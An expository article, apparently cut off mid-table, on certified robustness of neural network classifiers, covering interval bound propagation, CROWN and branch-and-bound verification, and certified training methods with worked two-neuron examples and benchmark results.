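# Certified robustness of neural networks: interval bounds, randomized smoothing and what a certificate guarantees about a thresholded decision

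## Scores, thresholds and certificates

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that develops proofs about what a neural network does when its input changes slightly. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which developers set by training it on examples. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one or more numbers. A content filter built on a network might give an uploaded image a suspicion score of 0.63 and block it because the score is above a fixed threshold, say 0.5. A robustness certificate for that image is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every version of the image changed slightly, within limits fixed in advance.

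Researchers mainly produce certificates in two ways. Interval bound propagation pushes ranges of values through the network, and randomized smoothing averages the network's output over random noise. Both usually start from a bound on scores, but the people who rely on the filter care about whether it blocks or allows an input. Whether that bound settles the decision depends on where the threshold lies.

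### From a score to a decision

Let s(x) be the network's score for an input x, and let t be the decision threshold, also written τ or η in the literature. The system decides "above" when s(x) is greater than t, and "below" otherwise. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, here 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13.

Many networks return several scores at once. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a classifier as a function that gives a confidence score to each of C classes and predicts the class with the highest one. This rule implicitly compares the differences between the top score and the others with a threshold of zero. If an image gets 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox", cat leads dog by 0.2 and fox by 0.3, and the prediction remains "cat" as long as both differences stay above zero. *SoK* defines robustness in the same terms, requiring the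 smallest difference between the true class's score and any rival's to be positive over all permitted changes to the input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) applies the same test to logits, the raw scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities.

With two classes whose probabilities add up to one, comparing them reduces to checking whether one exceeds 0.5. With three or more, a probability above 0.5 still guarantees first place, but a class can also win with less, such as 0.4 against 0.35 and 0.25. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) therefore require the lower bound on the top class's probability to exceed either 0.5 or the upper bound for every other class.

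Comparing separate bounds can waste information. If cat's score lies in [0.40, 0.60] and dog's in [0.30, 0.45], the intervals overlap and the comparison fails. But the scores may move together, so that every change that lowers cat to 0.40 also lowers dog to 0.30 and cat always stays ahead. A bound on the difference between the scores can detect this.

### Why researchers turned to proofs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network decide wrongly. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the classic case, in which faint noise changes a classifier's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon", although a person sees the same panda. The paper also lists physical versions, including eyeglasses that fool facial recognition and patches that make a vehicle's vision system read a stop sign as a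 speed limit.

Attackers usually find such inputs by following the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the output. Many early defences withstood the attacks their designers tried but failed against later ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and circumvented six completely and one partially. Because one working attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

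Testing cannot show this because, as Kaulen and colleagues point out, attacks are heuristic searches and can miss adversarial examples. A model's accuracy under the best available attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and it falls whenever someone invents a better attack. A proof gives a lower bound, which may understate the model's robustness but which no future attack of the covered kind can reduce.

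### What a certificate covers

A proof must specify exactly which changed versions of an input the certificate covers. These form the perturbation set, which usually contains every point within some distance ε of the original input. Researchers mostly measure this distance in two ways.

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/256, or about 0.031, contains every image in which each pixel has changed by at most about eight brightness levels, even if all the pixels change at once. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, so a given ℓ2 radius allows a large change to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel (from black to white), 80 levels to each of ten pixels, 25 levels to each of 100, or 8 levels to each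 of 1,000 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

A certificate for an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball may offer little protection against changes measured in the other norm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ in *Position*, a paper critical of how the field presents its guarantees. For an input of d numbers, a certificate with ℓ2 radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers an ℓ∞ change of about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level per pixel.

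Mangal and colleagues define the property that most certificates prove. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if it predicts the same class for x and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A certifier is a procedure that takes an input and returns yes or no. It is sound if it returns yes only for inputs where the property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it returns yes for all such inputs.

A refusal from an incomplete certifier is hard to interpret, because the input may be fragile or the proof method may be too weak. Most practical certifiers are still incomplete because complete verification is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as networks grow. Kaulen and colleagues report that hard cases often can't be solved within reasonable computing budgets. Randomized smoothing also relaxes soundness, since its certificates are wrong with a small probability that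 the user chooses, commonly 0.1%.

The certified radius is the largest distance within which a method can prove that the decision does not change. Suppose a score has two inputs, s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the threshold is 5. At the point (1, 1) the score is 7, so the margin is 2. The score changes fastest along the direction (3, 4), and moving against it lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, so the decision cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of 2/5 = 0.4. In an ℓ∞ ball, both inputs can fall by the full distance at once, so the score can fall by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and the safe distance shrinks to 2/7, about 0.29. Even a large margin gives a small safe distance if the score is steep. The slope of a real network is harder to calculate, and a sound method might prove an ℓ2 radius of only 0.25 when the true safe distance is 0.4.

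Researchers rate a whole model by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a stated radius.

### When an interval meets a threshold

Suppose a certifier returns correct lower and upper bounds on the score over the whole perturbation set. With a threshold of t = 0.5, three outcomes are possible.

| Bounds on the score | Position relative to 0.5 | Result |
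|---|---|---|
| [0.55, 0.70] | entirely above | certifies "above" |
| [0.20, 0.45] | entirely below | certifies "below" |
| [0.45, 0.78] | on both sides | certifies neither decision |

The bounds in the last row are as valid as the others. They prove that the score stays between 0.45 and 0.78 for every permitted change, and so never reaches 0.8. But the interval contains values on both sides of the 0.5 threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision. Some permitted change may push the score below 0.5. Or the true scores may run only from 0.52 to 0.71 and the method has overestimated the range, in which case a tighter method could certify "above".

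The result also depends on the threshold. At t = 0.4, the interval [0.45, 0.78] certifies "above" and [0.20, 0.45] certifies neither decision, although the network and the proofs are the same.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

People who describe a model as "certified" may mean that its score changes little, that its decision does not change, that its decision is correct, or that the system around it is safe. A certificate can establish one of these without establishing the others.

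A small change in the score can change the decision, so a tight bound on the score helps only if it keeps the whole interval on one side of the threshold. At t = 0.5, the interval [0.49, 0.51] certifies no decision, although it is only 0.02 wide. The interval [0.02, 0.48] is 23 times as wide but certifies "below" because it lies entirely under the threshold.

A stable decision can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with an expected score of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. Real models have a milder form of this problem. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 70.06% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but certified accuracy was only 56.08%. About 14% of images therefore had a certificate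 for a wrong label, which is about one in five of the certificates issued. The proofs were still valid, because they only concerned whether the label would change. An operator who does not know the true labels cannot tell which certificates are for wrong ones.

A certificate for small input changes doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. A rotated image usually lies far outside any small ℓp ball around the original, although a person would call it the same picture. The certificate also doesn't protect against attackers who plant a hidden trigger during training or copy the model. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may even harm security, because operators who trust the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections, and because an attacker who can see the certified radii can avoid searching within them.

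Mangal and colleagues take the more favourable view that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They cite work on vehicles and other machines that steer by camera. In that work, more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine, and robustly trained models tended to be more accurate at the points where they were locally robust. This supports using certificates as one part of a safety case. However, the correlation with accuracy was observed in particular models and does not follow from a certificate.

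### Certificates on a test set and certificates in use

Researchers compute certified accuracy before deployment, on a test set of unaltered inputs with known true labels. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on the original distribution is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε. The proof assumes that natural inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of a natural input. A finite test set gives only an estimate of this bound, subject to sampling error. The result describes the model's performance over many inputs and helps a developer choose between models.

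A deployed system receives an input x̃ that an attacker may already have altered, and it never sees the original x. The certificate must therefore be computed around x̃, with a perturbation set that contains x. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, x lies within ε of x̃, and a certificate of radius ε around x̃ proves that x and x̃ get the same decision. If certification fails, the system can abstain, for instance by passing the input to a person.

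Suppose, for example, that the input is a single number, the system decides "above" when that number is positive, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.5.

- An original at −0.2 is open to attack. The attacker can move it to 0.3 and flip the decision, but 0.3 is too close to the boundary for a certificate of radius 0.5, so the system abstains. To get a certificate on the wrong side the attacker would have to push the input past 0.5, a move of more than 0.7.
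- An original at −0.6 is safe from a flip and would count as certified on a clean test set. The attacker can still move it to −0.1, where the decision is unchanged but the certificate is gone, and the system abstains again.

An original input is guaranteed to keep its certificate under any attack within the budget only if it lies more than 1.0 from the boundary, which is twice the budget. Certified accuracy at radius ε is therefore a poor guide to how many attacked inputs a deployed system will accept. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful.

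For ℓp balls, the attacker's set and the defender's set have the same shape because distance is the same in both directions. For other kinds of change, the two sets can differ. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who may add words to a text. Getting from the received text back to the original requires deleting words, so the certificate must cover deletions.

Mangal and colleagues state the guarantee in use as a theorem: if the system does not abstain, the input is not an adversarial example. This is compatible with a theorem by Cullen and colleagues that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked. Mangal and colleagues assume an attacker who stays within ε, and they define an adversarial example as an altered input that gets a different class from its original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot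 change under those conditions, but they point out that the input may still have been altered and the prediction may still be wrong. They also consider attackers who exceed ε. In the example above, an attacker who moved the original from −0.2 to 0.6 would obtain a valid certificate for the wrong decision.

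## A two-input network bounded by interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range for each input number. It then computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the score. IBP can fail to certify a decision that no permitted change to the input can reverse, even in a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, which is small enough to bound by hand.

### The rules for each layer

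Most networks alternate between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant, which is written z = Wx + b in matrix form. An activation function then transforms each result separately. The most common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For affine layers, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, so that [0.9, 1.1] has centre 1.0 and radius 0.1. The layer's outputs then have

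- centre μ′ = Wμ + b
- radius r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. A neuron's output moves furthest when every input moves by its full radius in whichever direction pushes the sum the same way. The signs of the weights therefore drop out, and the contributions add up.

ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its smallest and largest outputs over a range [l, u] are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For example, [0.3, 0.7] stays the same and [−0.1, 1.1] becomes [0, 1.1]. The same rule works for any activation function that never decreases, including sigmoid and tanh.

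The affine rule uses two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, while an ordinary forward pass uses one. Gowal and colleagues therefore put the computation for IBP at about two ordinary forward passes. Apart from rounding errors, the method is sound, because each layer's ranges contain every value its neurons can reach.

### A correct bound that misses the decision

The example network has two hidden neurons, and its score is their sum:

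- h₁ = ReLU(z₁), with z₁ = x₁ − x₂
- h₂ = ReLU(z₂), with z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- s = h₁ + h₂

At the input (1.0, 0.5), both hidden neurons equal 0.5 and the score is 1.0. The table gives the ranges when each input can move by 0.1 and when each can move by 0.3.

| Quantity | Value at (1.0, 0.5) | Movement 0.1 | Movement 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.7, 1.3] |
| x₂ | 0.5 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.8] |
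| z₁ and z₂, each | 0.5 | [0.3, 0.7] | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| h₁ and h₂, each | 0.5 | [0.3, 0.7] | [0, 1.1] |
| Score, IBP bounds | 1.0 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0, 2.2] |
| Score, true range | 1.0 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.4, 1.6] |

Each input can move by up to 0.1 and all the weights in the first layer are 1 or −1, so the ranges of z₁ and z₂ each have a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Adding the two ranges gives IBP's bounds of [0.6, 1.4].

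The true range is narrower. Neither z₁ nor z₂ can become negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the score is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1. The second input cancels out. As x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the score runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

At a threshold of 0.5, IBP certifies the decision "above" because its lower bound is 0.6. At 0.7, it certifies neither decision because its interval contains values on both sides of the threshold, even though the score never falls below 0.8 and so the decision cannot change.

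The certified radius shows the same loss. For a movement of ε, up to 0.25, IBP's lower bound is 1 − 4ε and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. These fall to the threshold of 0.7 at ε = 0.075 and ε = 0.15 respectively, so IBP certifies the decision only for movements below 0.075, although the decision is safe for any below 0.15. For this network and input, the certified radius is half the true one at every threshold between 0 and 1.

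### Where the extra width comes from

h₁ reaches its minimum of 0.3 only at (0.9, 0.6), and h₂ reaches its minimum of 0.3 only at (0.9, 0.4). IBP adds the two minima to get a lower bound of 0.6 on the score, but x₂ can't be 0.6 and 0.4 at once. At (0.9, 0.6), h₁ is 0.3 but h₂ is 0.5, so the score is 0.8.

After the first layer, IBP keeps only a separate range for each neuron, with no record that the neurons share inputs. This is the dependency problem, and it arises whenever a variable occurs more than once in a calculation. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts their sum in [−5, 9], but x and y cancel, so the sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3].

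In the example network, the permitted inputs fill a square. The first layer rotates and enlarges it, so the reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond. IBP encloses the diamond in an upright square with twice its area, and the pair (0.3, 0.3) lies in a corner of that square that no input reaches. IBP then uses the whole square to bound the next layer. Mathematicians call this loss of precision the wrapping effect.

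In deep networks the excess multiplies. Krukowski and colleagues analyse layers that apply random rotations to n numbers, with no activation functions. The true range of each output stays about the same regardless of depth, but the IBP range grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer, which is about 8 when n is 100. After ten such layers, an input radius of 1 gives an IBP radius of about a billion and a true radius of about 8. Developers can train networks to have tight IBP bounds, but on an ordinary deep network the bounds are often too wide to certify any decision.

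### When a ReLU may switch off

If the inputs can move by up to 0.3, z₁ and z₂ can each fall to −0.1, so each ReLU is unstable, meaning it may be on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). IBP now bounds the output within [0, 2.2].

The formula 2x₁ − 1 no longer holds everywhere, but it still bounds the score from below, because ReLU(z) is never less than z. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and it equals 0.4 at (0.7, 0.5). Its maximum is 1.6, which it reaches when x₁ is 1.3 and both ReLUs are active.

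IBP also discards the relation between an unstable ReLU's input and output, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. Here the input range is [−0.1, 1.1] and the output range is [0, 1.1], so IBP allows an output of 0 when the input is 1.1, although ReLU would return 1.1. At a threshold of 0.3, no permitted change can alter the decision, but IBP's lower bound of 0 is too low to prove this.

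### Two scores and a probability

Comparing two classes by their separate bounds can also lose information because of the dependency problem. Suppose the same hidden neurons feed two class scores, A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₂, and each input can move by 0.1. IBP puts A in [0.6, 1.4] and B in [0.3, 0.7]. In the worst case for A, its lead over B is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so these ranges do not rule out a win for B.

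But A − B is h₁, which lies in [0.3, 0.7], so A always scores higher than B. Gowal and colleagues get this result by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer. The verifier subtracts B's weights from A's before it applies any ranges, so whatever the two scores have in common cancels. They show that the merged bound is never looser than the difference of separate bounds. Merging doesn't recover precision lost in earlier layers, so the single score s = h₁ + h₂ keeps its interval of [0.6, 1.4].

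Many networks with one output apply a sigmoid to turn the raw score s, or logit, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Because the sigmoid is increasing, p exceeds a threshold t exactly when s exceeds ln(t/(1 − t)), so applying the equivalent threshold to the logit does not change which decisions IBP can certify. A probability threshold of 0.668, for instance, corresponds to a logit threshold of about 0.7. In the example with movement 0.1, IBP's bounds on the probability are [0.646, 0.802] and the true range is [0.690, 0.769]. The true range lies entirely above 0.668, but IBP's lower bound does not, so IBP again fails to certify a decision that cannot change.

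With two classes, the probability of A is the sigmoid of A − B, so the two steps combine. Requiring A's probability to exceed 0.55 means requiring A − B > 0.20, which the direct bound of 0.3 satisfies. With three or more classes, a class's probability depends on all the logits, so a threshold on a single logit cannot replace a threshold on the probability.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses four steps to bound the score with linear functions of the inputs.

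1. Find a range for the input of every ReLU.
2. Replace each ReLU with two straight lines, one that stays above it over that range and one that stays below it.
3. Start from the score and substitute backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the smallest value of the lower formula and the largest value of the upper one over the perturbation set.

With a movement of 0.1, both ReLUs have the input range [0.3, 0.7]. ReLU(z) equals z throughout that range, so both bounding lines coincide with the function. Substituting backwards gives s = z₁ + z₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1. The shared input x₂ cancels because CROWN combines the terms before inserting the input ranges, which gives the exact range [0.8, 1.2]. CROWN therefore certifies the decision at a threshold of 0.7 and finds the full radius of 0.15. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues,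 2026) notes that linear bounds have no error when every step is linear, as is the case here over the whole perturbation set.

With a movement of 0.3, both ReLUs are unstable and the lines are only approximate. The upper line joins the two ends of the function, at (−0.1, 0) and (1.1, 1.1), so h ≤ (11/12)(z + 0.1). The lower line can be h ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when the positive part of the range is at least as long as the negative part, and α = 0 otherwise, which keeps the line as close to the function as possible. Here α is 1, and the two formulas are

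- lower: s ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.4
- upper: s ≤ (11/12)(2x₁ − 0.8), which is at most 1.65.

The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is slightly above the true maximum of 1.6. CROWN certifies "above" at a threshold of 0.3, which IBP failed to do.

The lower bound depends on the choice of slope. With α = 0.5 for both neurons it would be 0.2, and with α = 0 it would be 0. All three bounds are valid, so a program can search for the slopes that give the highest one. *Fast and Complete*, a 2020 paper, does this with a quick gradient-based procedure, in a method called α-CROWN.

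CROWN takes more computation than IBP because it runs a separate backward pass to compute each layer's ranges. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the time grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. They still bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute each on one processor core. CROWN also handles sigmoids, using tangents and chords in place of the two ReLU lines. These lines can add error, which is a practical reason to compare the logit with a converted threshold.

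### Dividing the problem

Suppose the threshold is 1.62 and each input can move by 0.3. The score never exceeds 1.6, so the decision is always "below", but CROWN cannot prove this because its upper bound is 1.65.

If the bounds over the whole perturbation set don't settle the decision, branch and bound divides the set and bounds the output on each part separately. It drops the parts whose bounds lie on the correct side of the threshold and splits the rest again. It also tries individual inputs, because one permitted input with an output on the wrong side disproves the claim. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that several earlier exact methods are special cases of this procedure.

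Splitting the range of x₁ once, at 1.0, is enough to prove the decision for the threshold of 1.62. If x₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.3, both ReLUs stay active and the upper bound is exactly 1.6. If x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.0, CROWN's upper bound is about 1.07. Both bounds are below 1.62.

Splitting x₂ first would have lowered the bound only to about 1.63, which is still above the threshold. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the input with the largest product. Here x₂ has a coefficient of zero, so the rule picks x₁.

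Branching can tighten even IBP's bound enough to certify the decision. In the earlier case, with movement 0.1 and threshold 0.7, IBP's lower bound is 0.8 minus the width of x₂'s range. The full range has width 0.2, so the bound is 0.6. Halving the range raises the bound to 0.7, which is still not above the threshold. Quartering it raises the bound to 0.75, so with four parts IBP proves what CROWN proves in one pass.

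Splitting the input ranges works for small problems like this one, but halving the range of each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers once would produce 2 to the power of 150,528 parts. For images, verifiers usually split an unstable ReLU into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Once every unstable ReLU has been split, the network is linear in each case.

Each case has a condition, however, which ordinary bound propagation ignores. In the earlier example with threshold 0.3 and movement 0.3, suppose a verifier splits both ReLUs. If both are off, the score is 0, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, but no permitted input falls in this case. If z₁ and z₂ were both negative, their sum 2x₁ − 1 would be negative, so x₁ would be below 0.5, while every permitted x₁ is at least 0.7. A verifier that ignored the conditions could never rule out this case, so it would not be complete.

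*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem by adding each condition to the linear formula with an adjustable multiplier β. In the case above, z₁ + z₂ is negative by assumption, so for any positive β the score of 0 is at least β(z₁ + z₂) = β(2x₁ − 1). Over the permitted inputs this is at least 0.4β. With β = 1 the lower bound is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the verifier can drop the case. The bound also rises without limit as β grows, which confirms that no permitted input satisfies the assumption. Earlier verifiers handled the conditions with linear programming, a standard but slower optimisation method. Wang and colleagues report that their approach is up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming, largely because it runs well on graphics processors.

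### What completeness costs

The number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU. Two allow four combinations of on and off, and thirty allow about a billion. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the difficulty to choosing among these combinations, because once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve efficiently. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide, if they can be deep. Every known complete method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, although good bounds often let a verifier drop most cases early.

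The program α,β-CROWN combines adjustable slopes and multipliers with branch and bound. Li and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which it first searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds, and only then starts to branch, processing tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. For a thresholded decision, the user gets one of three answers: a proof that the decision holds, an input that reverses it, or "unknown" if time runs out. Unlike a failure to certify with IBP, a counterexample shows that the decision can change.

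α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. One set of problems in the competition shows where its limits lie. It contains 60 robustness questions about six image classifiers, and its designers deliberately took 18 of them from cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide within 1,000 seconds.

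## Image classifiers trained to have tight interval bounds

A verifier may be unable to determine whether one network's decision is robust, yet do so quickly for another network of the same size. In certified training, developers make a network easier to verify by computing bounds on its scores during training and adjusting the weights until the bounds are tight enough to certify decisions.

Researchers mostly test the idea on image classifiers. The score is one class's logit minus the largest of the other logits, the decision threshold is zero, and the certificate proves that the score stays positive within an ℓ∞ distance ε of the input. The usual benchmarks are CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes) with ε = 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight brightness levels per pixel, and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes) with ε = 1/255.

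### Why ordinary networks resist certification

Small changes to the input can flip many decisions of an ordinarily trained network, so those decisions can't be certified as robust. Gowal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an error rate of 16.66% on unaltered images. Changes of up to 2/255 raised the error rate to 87.24%, and changes of up to 8/255 raised it to 100%.

Adversarial training removes much of this weakness. At each step the developer attacks the current network and trains it on the altered images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at 2/255 for *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods. It classified 88.67% of clean test images correctly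 and 72.41% under strong attacks. Yet a complete verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten images. Ten images are too few to estimate the certification rate, but the gap between observed and provable robustness is large.

IBP is even less likely to succeed on such networks, because its bounds are far too wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this by tightness, the width of an output's true range divided by the width of its IBP range. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact. The two-neuron network in the previous section has a tightness of 0.5 when each input can move by 0.1, because the score's true range is 0.4 wide and IBP's is 0.8 wide.

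For two linear layers with random starting weights and n neurons between them, tightness is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 when n is 500. It falls exponentially as layers are added. Adversarial training hardly helps. A small network that Mao, Müller and colleagues trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, had a tightness of 0.001, so IBP's ranges were about a thousand times too wide for very small input changes.

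Two sets of weights can produce the same scores but give IBP bounds of different tightness. Near the input (1.0, 0.5), the two-neuron network's score was 2x₁ − 1, but IBP's bounds were too wide because they did not account for x₂ cancelling out. If both hidden neurons computed ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) instead, the score near that input would be the same and IBP would return its exact range, [0.8, 1.2]. Certified training searches for weights that give tight IBP bounds.

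### Training on the worst case

In work first released in 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the IBP bounds themselves. For each training image, IBP gives a range for every class's logit. They form a set of worst-case logits by taking the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class, then apply the usual classification loss, cross-entropy:

ℓ(z, y) = ln(1 + Σ e^(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over every class i other than the true class y

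The loss is small when the true class has a large lead over every other class. In the worst-case logits, each of these leads is as small as the bounds allow, so the loss on them is at least as high as the loss from any permitted change to the input.

The two-class example from the previous section had logits of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, with IBP ranges of [0.6, 1.4] and [0.3, 0.7]. If A is the true class, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)), about 0.474. The worst-case logits are 0.6 and 0.7, which give a loss of about 0.744. With two classes, the true class leads exactly when the loss is below ln 2, about 0.693, so these bounds do not certify the decision. Merging the subtraction of the two logits into the last layer raises the lower bound on A's lead to 0.3, which lowers the worst-case loss to 0.554 and certifies the decision. Gowal and colleagues use the merged form in training and report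 a small but consistent gain.

The full training loss combines both terms:

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ(ε), y)

Here z is the vector of ordinary logits, ẑ(ε) is the vector of worst-case logits at radius ε, and κ sets how much ordinary accuracy counts relative to certified robustness. The bounds are simple functions of the network's weights, so standard gradient-based training can tighten them.

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which makes the loss the same as in ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to the target. Their tests showed that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing also helped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network at test radius 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

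The method trains quickly. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a leading certified method of the time. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for perturbations of up to 8/255 rose to 32.04%, from 21.78% in earlier work.

Training also made the bounds much tighter. At 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of test images, almost as many as the 32.04% certified with a far slower exact solver. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with 44.12% certified by IBP and 50.02% with the solver. But the training reduced clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly. At 8/255 it was 49.49%, compared with 83.34% after ordinary training.

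### Four changes to the recipe

Later researchers tried to recover some of the lost accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues describe the main steps.

CROWN-IBP (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses IBP to compute the hidden layers' ranges, then makes a single backward pass of linear bounds from the output, whereas CROWN makes one for every layer. As ε grows during training, the method shifts from these tighter bounds to plain IBP bounds. A later refinement bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class's lead, which greatly reduces computation when there are 200 classes.

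Shi and colleagues (2021) kept plain IBP and changed how training starts. With standard random weights, IBP ranges grow from layer to layer and can explode early in training. Shi and colleagues draw smaller initial weights so that the ranges keep a roughly constant width. They also add batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input, and a penalty that controls how many neurons are active. With these changes, the increase in ε no longer takes hundreds of passes through the data. Mao, Müller and colleagues point out that smaller weights don't make the IBP range tighter relative to the true range, because scaling the weights changes both by the same factor.

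SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies IBP to only a small part of the perturbation set:

1. Run a PGD attack to find an altered image with a high loss.
2. Place a box of radius λε around that image, inside the original perturbation set.
3. Propagate the small box with IBP and train on the resulting worst-case loss.

This is ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0. For example, when ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.5, the box extends 4/255 in each direction.

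MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, adds the two kinds of loss directly:

L = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss

The attack loss can be too low because the attack may miss the worst image, and the IBP loss can be too high because its bounds are loose. A mixture can therefore come closer to the true worst-case loss than either loss alone. In the two-class example, the true worst-case loss is 0.554 and IBP without merging gives 0.744. If the attack finds the worst case, a weight of α = 0.1 on the IBP loss gives a mixed loss of 0.573.

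The SABR and MTL-IBP training losses are not sound upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. The final certificates are still valid because they come from a separate sound verifier, which checks the trained network over the whole perturbation set.

### Clean and certified accuracy

All results in the table are for the same seven-layer convolutional architecture and are percentages of test images. The 2024 columns come from Mao, Balauca and Vechev, who retrained each method with better-tuned settings and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The 2026 columns come from Kaulen and colleagues, who found many configurations for each method and selected one that compares well with the 2024 result.

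| Benchmark | Method | Clean, 2024 | Certified, 2024 | Clean, 2026 | Certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
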